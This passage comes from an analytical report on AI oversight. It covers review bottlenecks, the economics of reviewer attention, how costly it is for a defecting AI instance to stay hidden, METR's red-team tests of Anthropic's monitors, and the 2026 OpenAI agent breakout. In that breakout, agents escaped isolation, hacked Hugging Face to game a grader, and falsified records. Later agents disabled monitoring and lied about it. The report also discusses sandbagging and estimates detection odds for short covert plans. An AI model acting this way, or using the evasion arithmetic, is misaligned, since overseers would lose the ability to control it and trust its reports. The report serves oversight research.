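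The company coped by sending less work to people. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received written comments from a person fell from 39% to 21%, and about half continued to get a human approval with no comment. In the formula's terms, the company lowered *f*, the share of work that waits for a person, because it could not bring *d*, the length of the wait, back to its old level.

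This did not obviously lower quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and his colleagues warn that this measure would miss problems that develop more slowly, such as code becoming hard to maintain. It would probably also miss deliberate sabotage, since a defecting instance would have good reason to write changes that nobody wants to undo.

Human review has also become less thorough in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People still reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. But reviewers wrote 46% as many comments per line on them as before, and 36% as many on pull requests with signs of AI use. For the 42 accounts that submitted the most pull requests, generally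 with automation tools, the share that a person reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%. Part of that fall reflects a change in which projects were active. Among projects active throughout, the typical figure was 40%.

Fewer review comments per line could also mean that the code has become cleaner or wordier. But some staff at AI companies do say they look at code less closely than they used to. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in 2026 that he barely looks at raw code any more.

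Reviewers increasingly use AI to keep up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and its interviews suggest that rising volume led some developers to do so. When a reviewer is near capacity, a small increase in capacity greatly shortens delays. In the queue example with 9.5 arrivals an hour, raising the reviewer's capacity from ten items an hour to eleven cuts the average delay from two hours to 40 minutes. But the reviewer then relies on one AI's account of another's work, which is weaker protection if both are copies of the same model.

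### From code to finished software

Review is one of several human stages between writing code and delivering a program. Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the gain from AI remains after these stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Developers who used every kind of AI tool in the study, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (finished versions of a program).

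The researchers attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and the *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, a stage would need the two in fixed proportions. They estimate a value of 0.25, so extra code helps little without extra human effort, and even unlimited code would raise final output only to a limited extent. They based this estimate on autocomplete alone because the newer agents act at several stages at once, and they describe the model as highly stylised.

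The gap between 180% and 30% is much larger than the slowdown caused by oversight, because people would have to decide what to build and whether it is ready even if they trusted the AI completely. Some of the extra code may also not have been worth releasing. The gap may narrow, since newer agents already open pull requests as well as write code.

The findings suggest that a company whose agents become ten times faster will not itself become ten times faster while people still handle some stages of the work. A defecting instance that doesn't need to release anything or serve customers could skip most of these stages, including those unrelated to oversight.

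### The price of attention

Even a company that hires enough reviewers has to keep them attentive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that this becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable, a problem they call the human–AI contracting paradox. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative explains that reviewers of a reliable system spend their effort on work that is almost always correct, so the pay needed to keep them careful rises sharply.

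*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a more general version of the result. Let *p* be the probability that the AI makes an error, and *q*(*e*) the probability that a reviewer who puts in effort *e* finds it. The final result is then wrong with probability

*p* · (1 − *q*(*e*))

If the reviewer's pay depends only on whether the final result is right, effort affects the pay only when the AI has made an error. Suppose a careful check takes a dollar's worth of effort and always finds the error. If the AI is wrong with probability *p* and the reviewer gets a bonus of *B* dollars for each correct result, checking is worth *p* · *B* on average, so the reviewer will check only if *B* is at least 1/*p*. The bonus must be at least $10 an item if the AI is wrong one time in ten and $1,000 if it is wrong one time in a thousand, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

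No company would pay that much. The Wharton summary suggests that firms may instead delay adopting better AI, accept its occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. It recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. This is good advice for catching honest mistakes, but a defecting instance could do its damage in the work where the AI has the best record, because people would check that work least.

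A company could also plant known errors among the items. If one item in twenty contained a planted error, a bonus of $20 would be enough no matter how reliable the AI became. But planted items also take time to review, so a reviewer who already receives 9.5 real items an hour would receive ten, and at that rate the backlog never clears.

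## Do defecting instances escape the slowdown?

Classifiers, approvals and review queues slow only the instances that have to wait for them. A defecting instance that stays at its assigned job waits as long as its honest copies do, and it must also hide what it is doing. An instance in a rogue deployment, which runs outside the company's safety measures, avoids these delays, but it has to find computing power, keep its access and avoid detection. In both cases, concealment takes time and effort and makes the instance miss opportunities.

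### Misbehaving on the job

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, one of its strongest models at the time, describes six ways a model working inside the company could prepare the ground for serious harm. Four take place within ordinary work: doing safety research badly on purpose, sabotaging a few well-chosen experiments, leaving weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, and tampering with those models' training data. The other two are copying a model's weights out of the company and setting up a lasting rogue deployment inside it.

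An instance that misbehaves while doing its assigned work has little time for its own aims, because it still has to work at the pace people expect. If it can divert a tenth of its effort without anyone noticing, it has 48 minutes in every eight hours for those aims, and its commands still go through the same checks. In a rogue deployment, it would have all eight hours. That tenfold gain is far larger than the 3% it would gain by avoiding a 2-second check on half of its 30-second steps.

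A defecting worker can also get ahead by slowing the honest work through deliberate underperformance, known as *sandbagging*. For projects that at least one employee treats as a main priority, Anthropic judged that selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed to correctly implement a particular experiment or safeguard. Even doubling that time would delay the work much more than companies' current automated checks seem to.

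Each lapse by a sandbagging worker can look like an honest mistake. But the worker would have to sandbag very often to do much damage, and to avoid suspicion it could lapse no more often than people would expect from its record on other work. Sabotaging a few chosen experiments takes fewer actions, but each is more suspicious. Anthropic thinks that catching even a low percentage of such attempts would probably be enough, because staff would then search for similar ones. If monitors catch each attempt independently with a 5% chance, a model that makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of being caught at least once.

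### The price of staying hidden

Let *h* be the share of its time that an unmonitored instance spends on hiding. Its speed compared with that of a monitored worker is then

*r* · (1 − *h*)

and it comes out ahead only if *h* is below 1 − 1/*r*. Against the 2-second check, it could afford about two minutes of hiding an hour. Against the human approvals that gave an *r* of 2.2, it could afford nearly 33. So when a company speeds up its checks, less hiding is enough to wipe out the advantage of escaping.

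Apart from any time it takes, hiding also leaves an instance with fewer resources, most obviously less computing power. Wiblin (2026) explains in *Landmark new METR report*, a video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that an unnoticed deployment at Anthropic in the spring of 2026 might have had enough computing power for about one copy of an existing frontier model. If the company's monitored workers used as much as a thousand such copies, the deployment's share would be only about 0.1%. It could grow, but then more of the company's chips would be unaccounted for.

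A defecting instance also can't openly ask for help. When a monitored worker gets stuck, it can ask an engineer, call in other agents or request more access. A defecting instance has to deceive people or recruit other instances, and each message it sends gives monitors more to find. Some steps require other people by design. For instance, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to a model's weights.

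A defecting instance also has few safe chances to test a plan. Agents do best when they can make many small attempts and quickly see whether each one worked, but a failed attempt to get past a company's security may give the instance away. Agents are also weaker at messy work they have to direct themselves. Wiblin mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in four runs.

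A defecting instance would also have to keep its records consistent from the start, since it can't know which of them people will read. If somebody investigates, they can compare session transcripts, command histories, cloud records and bills, and one inconsistency may expose the whole deployment.

These costs affect how much speed is worth. Some of the danger of discovery grows with the number of actions, and some grows with time. Let *a* be the chance that any one action gives the instance away, and *b* the chance per second that somebody finds it for another reason, such as a routine look at the bills. A plan of *n* actions that take *w* seconds each stays hidden to the end with a probability of about

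exp(−*n* · (*a* + *b* · *w*))

where exp(*x*) is 2.718 raised to the power *x*. Take 1,000 actions at 20 seconds each. One action in a thousand gives the instance away, and discoveries for other reasons come once a week on average. The plan then has a 35.6% chance of staying hidden. Working twice as fast raises this only to 36.2%. Working half as fast raises it to 57%, if the extra care halves *a*.

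The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a defecting instance might choose to give up its speed. Speed matters more when the risk of being caught depends on how much time has passed, for example when a monitor will read the whole session within half an hour.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The best public evidence on whether AI models could meet these demands comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public facts could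 be published, and then wrote the public report.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

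That limit comes from the agents' uneven abilities. When progress was easy to check, as in finding software flaws or rebuilding an existing program, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, the abilities most needed for concealment. When they tried to hide something, they made obvious mistakes, such as offering incoherent justifications.

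METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or seem to finish. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once the task was hard enough. But METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Wiblin suggests that the most likely reason for a rogue deployment in 2026 was an agent seeking more computing power to complete its assignment. Such an agent might need the extra computing power for only a few hours, and would have little reason to build anything that lasts.

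### Three weeks inside Anthropic

Part of METR's evidence came from David Rein, a METR staff member who spent three weeks working inside Anthropic in March 2026. He played the part of a defecting Claude and tested some of the systems that monitor the company's agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, an outside evaluator works within the company and has access much like an employee's.

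Rein got past the monitors with modest effort, and Anthropic began fixing the problems as he found them. METR still thinks the models of the time would have found this very hard. Rein could plan in private, and METR believes monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been able to read his notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language on hard tasks, and their companies could read that reasoning. Carlsmith's reminder that the AIs would have to escape first therefore applies to some extent inside a company too.

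Rein also wrote 32 plans for defeating Anthropic's monitoring, half of them effective and half not, and asked models to tell them apart. The best internal Anthropic models did little better than guessing. With only 32 plans, a model with a true accuracy of 60% would often score close to half. Still, recognising a good plan is probably easier than inventing one and carrying it out.

Rein judged that Anthropic's monitoring could easily miss any particular rogue action by a badly misaligned model. But the model would have to take many actions to achieve much, and he estimated that the company would catch it within a few days, or weeks at most. He thought it might by then have planted some weaknesses to make later sabotage easier, but that Anthropic would find and undo most of them.

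An unmonitored instance that takes 20 seconds per command could run nearly 13,000 commands in three days. To have an even chance of going undetected that long, it could give itself away no more than about once in 19,000 commands, even if nothing else exposed it. Agents that made obvious mistakes when they tried to hide probably gave themselves away far more often than that.

The estimate is one person's judgement about part of Anthropic's systems. METR's outside exercise at OpenAI later in 2026 found several such weaknesses there too, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards it relies on in practice, but METR had not evaluated the fixes.

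### The limits of the evidence

METR openly describes the influence the four companies kept over its report. Any of them could have left the pilot silently before approving the release of its information. They could redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected these decisions. However, the companies had no right to approve the final text, and METR stands by its conclusions.

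Such omissions are more likely to hide weaknesses in oversight than strengths, so agents may have had more opportunity than the report suggests. They matter less to the finding that agents were bad at stealth, because METR ran many of those tests itself.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 but had not published a second Frontier Risk Report by early December. In November it published a narrower study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), with stronger disclosure rights. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, though it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review covered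 automated research, so it does not update the March finding on rogue deployments.

More regular evidence may follow. Charnock and colleagues report that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, in Anthropic's case on a continuing basis. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Frequent reports would help because models are changing so fast that a finding from March is of limited use in December.

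### Is hiding becoming cheaper?

In the report that described rogue deployments as fragile, METR also predicted that their plausible robustness would increase substantially "in the coming months". General ability has risen since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study from November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the length of tasks that AI models can complete successfully half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have grown nearly fivefold since the March assessment.

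Most of those are software tasks, on which agents were already strong. The study also found improvement on hard-to-score work, which is closer to what concealment requires, but neither result measures how well an agent can hide.

More direct evidence comes from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 2 December 2026. The paper reports from AISI's tests of unreleased models that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Anthropic had already found in April that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at keeping its intentions out of its written reasoning. If this continues, models may no longer have to plan where monitors can read, a handicap that METR thought would have stopped them in Rein's exercise.

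In October, models still seemed relatively bad at hiding. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, points out that agents in the year's serious incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in company logs. This evidence is somewhat one-sided, since an agent that hid well would not appear on a list of known incidents. Rein worries that agents could learn to interfere with the tools that record their actions, and wants companies to protect those tools as critical security infrastructure.

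How much concealment slows defecting instances also depends on whether anyone is looking. METR's limit on what agents could hide applies to an active investigation, which something has to prompt. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises this problem in a critique of Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not secretly work against the company. DeepMind had assumed that oversight of its AI systems would work at least as well as oversight of its employees. The reviewers doubted that human review would keep up with AI's output or stay as careful. They added that oversight is no longer independent of the systems it oversees if AI also writes the monitors and logging tools.

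The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar objection to Anthropic's August 2026 assessment in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong covert abilities and that it would catch a lasting rogue deployment. Mowshowitz accepted the first claim for now but doubted the second. Anthropic had run an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three cases they broke into real systems. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to search its old records. The tests had been set up incorrectly, and Mowshowitz doesn't suggest that the models were hiding. This casts more doubt on Rein's estimate of days or weeks, because even conspicuous behaviour can go unseen for longer if nobody checks the right records.

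In its April report, Anthropic rated monitoring as a moderate safeguard against targeted sabotage within assigned work, but a weak one against a persistent rogue deployment. It also rated its monitoring of computing use as weak. It put more weight on its belief that the model was unlikely to use a rogue deployment for harm.

Concealment may barely slow an instance that needs only a short time. Such an instance doesn't have to keep its access for weeks, recruit help or prepare for an investigation that will begin after it has finished. Thirty actions at 20 seconds each take ten minutes and, with the chances of discovery assumed earlier, would go undiscovered to the end 97% of the time. In one OpenAI case that Rein cites, the company's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A ten-minute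 plan would have finished before such an alert. With a ten-second blocking check on every action, the plan would have taken fifteen minutes, and any of the thirty checks could have stopped it.

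## What happened when OpenAI's agents worked outside their limits in 2026?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in the break-in at Hugging Face that led OpenAI to pause some of its research. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. It may also be the most fully documented example of how long a company can take to notice what its agents are doing.

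Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers events from the first warning signs to the clean-up. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

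The agents were taking a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. They were defecting instances because nobody had authorised what they did outside the test. But OpenAI had launched them, so they were not a rogue deployment in the narrower sense of instances that run without human knowledge.

### Warning signs from May to July

On 8 May, during training, an agent received a task that needed files from the internet, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get out of its environment and failed. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note on a shared internal service asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. At about that time, an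 internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the shared service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents kept using the service for another week, until their heavy traffic crashed it late on 4 July.

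The crash led to a fuller investigation. Responders discovered on 5 July how much control the agents had and took the service offline. They had a rebuilt version running early the next morning, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. But agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. They had a new message board that afternoon.

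OpenAI had repaired the service, but the model that did most of the damage had trained while the old board and the internet access were available. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for working around missing or broken tools, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run. Responders had described the message board on 27 June, but more than a week later the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it or understand its importance.

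### The intrusion into Hugging Face

From 7 July, OpenAI's researchers launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some with enough budget to run for days. At about 23:00 on 8 July, one of them started what became the main message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. About 95% were copies of a highly persistent research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

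Agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July and ran their first commands on its systems at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an external process ended the runs but do not know what it was. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it cannot have stopped them in response. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

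Accounts differ on when the incident began, mostly because they count from different events. OpenAI dates the first outside access after the rebuild to 8 July, and says agents began sending outside requests on a large scale on 9 July. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cites two people who put the attempt to break out at around 9 July. It also cites Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, who dated the intrusion to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's later analysis dates the hacking to 9–13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

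### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an attack. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's own systems. Agents running on a different internal model had found material that the earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Responders began to stop the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, the passwords and keys that computer systems use to identify themselves. They also solved one of the problems the test had set, three minutes before the shutdown began.

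On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and found one of OpenAI's internal addresses. The companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

Reuters' sources gave a different order of events. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that two of them said OpenAI realised on 16 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, that its agent was responsible. Four people, including Wolf, said the companies first spoke on 20 July. OpenAI told Reuters that Reuters' reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. If both dates are right, OpenAI knew for four days before it told Hugging Face, which had by then contacted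 the FBI.

On OpenAI's dates, the delay before it recognised its agents' role depends on where one starts counting:

| Starting point | Date | Days until 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet through the shared service | 26 May | 55 |
| Staff receive an alert and let the test continue | 27 June | 23 |
| Agents reach the internet after the rebuild | 8 July | 12 |
| The intrusion into Hugging Face begins | 11 July | 9 |
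| Hugging Face announces the attack | 16 July | 4 |
| OpenAI receives the alert that leads to the discovery | 19 July | 1 |

The 12-day figure is the best measure for the July attack, because the earlier dates involve other runs and some different agents. OpenAI took 55 days to understand that it had a recurring problem. Both periods might have been longer without Hugging Face, whose records allowed OpenAI to connect the two investigations.

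Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thought OpenAI should have been reading its agents' logs. In Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), he called this "101 of agent monitoring" and said he did not know why the leading companies weren't doing it. OpenAI routinely read its coding agents' records, but it had monitored research runs like this one much less. The alerts on 27 June and 19 July came from ordinary cybersecurity tools, which look for unusual computer activity and do not read an agent's reasoning.

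### Speed and numbers

OpenAI had switched off several safeguards for the whole test, so agents that obeyed the rules and agents that broke them all worked without the usual checks. The two groups therefore worked at about the same speed, and the case doesn't measure how much oversight slows agents down. It does show how much a large group of agents can do before anyone responds.

The only estimate of how long people would have needed comes from unnamed sources. The Star's *OpenAI models pulled off hack in hours that usually takes weeks* (2026) cites people familiar with the incident who thought a skilled human would typically take a couple of weeks. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) attributes the comparison to Bloomberg's sources. Neither OpenAI nor the independent investigators give an estimate. The "hours" in The Star's headline fits the 13-hour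 spread through Hugging Face's systems better than the whole attack, which lasted more than two days and followed three days of preparation.

Even if the estimate is right, it compares one person with hundreds of agents. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, so finishing in 13 hours would be roughly six times faster. But if 700 agents had each worked all 13 hours, they would have used 9,100 agent-hours, more than a hundred times the human figure. The real total was lower because many agents joined late or left early, but the comparison still suggests that the group was fast mainly because it was large.

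Hugging Face's count of hacking actions supports the same conclusion. The company counted more than 17,600, according to the Washington Examiner. Spread evenly over four days, that is one every 20 seconds, the same pace as the single agent in this report's first example. The total averages only about 25 actions for each of the 700 agents, but much of their other work took place on OpenAI's machines, where Hugging Face could not have counted it.

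Working in large numbers let the agents share discoveries. On 11 July, hundreds dropped other projects after one agent found a way to obtain Hugging Face's data. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances on the test so that others could learn from the results.

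OpenAI had tried to isolate each agent, so an agent that followed the rules had to work alone. The earlier formulas for the slowdown leave out this disadvantage of oversight. Isolation can prevent a thousand agents from building on each other's work, even though it doesn't make any of them wait.

Working together also slowed the agents down at times. They duplicated effort, argued over shared equipment and sometimes crashed their own runs with failed experiments. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages. They also developed rules for pausing work and vetoing each other's plans, but did not always use them well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead.

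Speed mattered more against Hugging Face than against OpenAI. At a quarter of their actual pace, the agents would have needed about 52 hours to gain the access they gained in 13. They would have finished on the evening of 13 July, the day Hugging Face shut them out. OpenAI would still have taken nearly another week to realise that its agents were involved.

The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* (2026) calls the attack loud and reports that security researchers think a capable human team would have used the same old techniques. A loud attack should be easier to notice, but only if someone is monitoring the systems where it happens.

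### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were trying to cheat on their test. Many of its problems were impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems, and that these made up 93% of the problems agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the problems. But they believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to deceive or interfere with the grader. Agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information there about how the grader worked.

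The investigators used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the grader or its source code. About 60 were mainly trying to understand the grader, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

In fact, OpenAI had not set up a grader that read the agents' records, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks. But more than half of the activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack went into plans for deceiving or tampering with the test. In the terms used earlier, the agents spent more than half their time on concealment they did not need.

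That imaginary check delayed the cheating agents without slowing any honest ones. But it would be a poor basis for a safety policy, because it also gave the cheating agents a reason to attack another company.

The agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak examples of agents trying to avoid human attention. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of an agent's actions. All the cases the investigators found were small tests that were easy to spot, and the agents said they were trying to fool the grader. OpenAI took 12 days to recognise the activity even though the agents were barely hiding from its staff. That delay falls within the days or weeks that Rein estimated for Anthropic, but a group that worked harder at concealment might have gone unnoticed for longer.

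Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. Between three and six considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

None of this suggests that the agents were seeking lasting power. But the investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their behaviour developed in training. The agents' persistence and willingness to help each other could serve other aims just as well.

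The investigation had other limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it redacted some figures to protect intellectual property, though the investigators say they noted any redactions that were important to their conclusions. Their first set of transcripts covered only around 30% of the messages about the attack. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them a much larger set, covering a little over 90% of activity on the main board. The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, although copies of the same model had joined the attack. They found no specific case of it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

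### Would the normal safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have identified the activity as unsafe. It offers three kinds of evidence, of unequal value.

OpenAI's classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged what the models wrote during the test. But the test required models to attack software, so the classifiers would probably also have flagged an agent that was following its instructions. They could therefore have prevented the incident by blocking the whole exercise, but this does not show that they could distinguish authorised hacking from unauthorised hacking.

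OpenAI also measured how often models tried to compromise systems outside the test when they ran with the instructions and software from its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the simpler instructions it gives research models. OpenAI does not say whether the models in these experiments could find a message board full of other agents, like the one that drew many agents into the July attack.

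The most relevant evidence concerns *auto-review*, which, like Anthropic's auto mode, is a blocking check on actions that need extra permissions. OpenAI later applied it to some of the runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. It would therefore probably have flagged an agent early if the agent needed several such actions to make progress. These results are preliminary too. OpenAI does not report how many runs it tested or the false alarm rate, so the results do not show how much the check would have slowed honest agents.

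OpenAI also says that the monitoring it introduced after the incident, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. This is plausible, since the agents described their plans openly. But the team would still have had to act on the alert. On 27 June, staff received an alert, correctly traced it to the test and let the test continue. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts makes pausing the default.

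The independent investigators did not assess any of these claims because their remit did not cover how well safeguards worked. They say only that the cybersecurity classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

### The October cases

OpenAI later published reports of other misbehaviour by its agents. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 cases by 16 October, most from May or June.

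Four days later OpenAI described two more recent cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, agents doing routine work took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in their tasks, an explanation it called "benign", but also said it had no satisfying explanation.

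Excessive persistence could explain why an agent removes an obstacle, and it would fit what happened in July, but it explains the false denial less well. Whatever the cause, an agent that weakens monitoring may gain more time than one that avoids a short check, because its later actions become harder to notice. OpenAI had chosen to run the July test without some of its usual safeguards, whereas the agents in the October cases weakened the oversight themselves.

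## What do human insiders and intruders show?

Employees who cheat their employers are the closest human counterpart to defecting instances, because they misuse access they were given for another purpose and work among colleagues who follow the rules. Fraud at work usually takes about a year, which suggests that dodging the rules doesn't make these employees much faster than their colleagues, or that speed isn't what they need.

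### Fraud at work

That figure comes from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Its members supplied details of 2,402 cases from 143 countries that they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected. A third were detected within six months, but 5% lasted more than five years. The median was 18 months in the 2016 edition and has been 12 since 2022.

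Frauds that last longer cost far more. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds detected within six months and $1,115,000, or 28 times as much, for those that ran for more than five years. The long frauds lasted at least ten times as long as the short ones, so judging by these medians, they took money less than three times as fast, and most of the difference in losses comes from how long they ran.

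The study also breaks down losses by who committed the fraud:

| Who committed the fraud | Loss per month | Median duration | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $4,600 | 12 months | $55,000 |
| Two people | $10,400 | 12 months | $125,000 |
| Three or more people | $27,000 | 12 months | $324,000 |
| Employee | $6,300 | 8 months | $50,000 |
| Manager | $8,900 | 14 months | $125,000 |
| Owner or executive | $20,700 | 23 months | $475,000 |

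Owners and executives took 9.5 times as much as ordinary employees. They stole about 3.3 times as fast and went undetected for about 2.9 times as long. Executives can reach larger sums and fewer people question them, so their faster pace probably has little to do with how quickly they work.

Groups of three or more took nearly six times as much as people acting alone. The median time before employers caught them was the same, even though each extra person could make a mistake or confess. AI instances can work together in their hundreds, so the effect of group size may matter more for them than how fast any one of them works.

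Most of the fraudsters put some effort into concealment. Only 11% of cases involved no attempt to hide the fraud, and in 39% somebody had created false paper documents.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, more than any other source, followed by internal audit with 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. Automated transaction monitoring found only 3%, but it took a median of seven months, compared with 12 for tips. Frauds that the organisation learned about from the police had typically run for 24 months. Monitoring may have worked faster, or it may have caught mainly the kinds of fraud that are easy to see in data.

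ACFE can study only discovered frauds, so the best-hidden ones are missing and the true typical duration could be longer. Fraud also pays out month by month, so a patient fraudster gains more. An employee who wants to do one destructive thing has less reason to wait, and would not appear in these figures.

### Jérôme Kerviel

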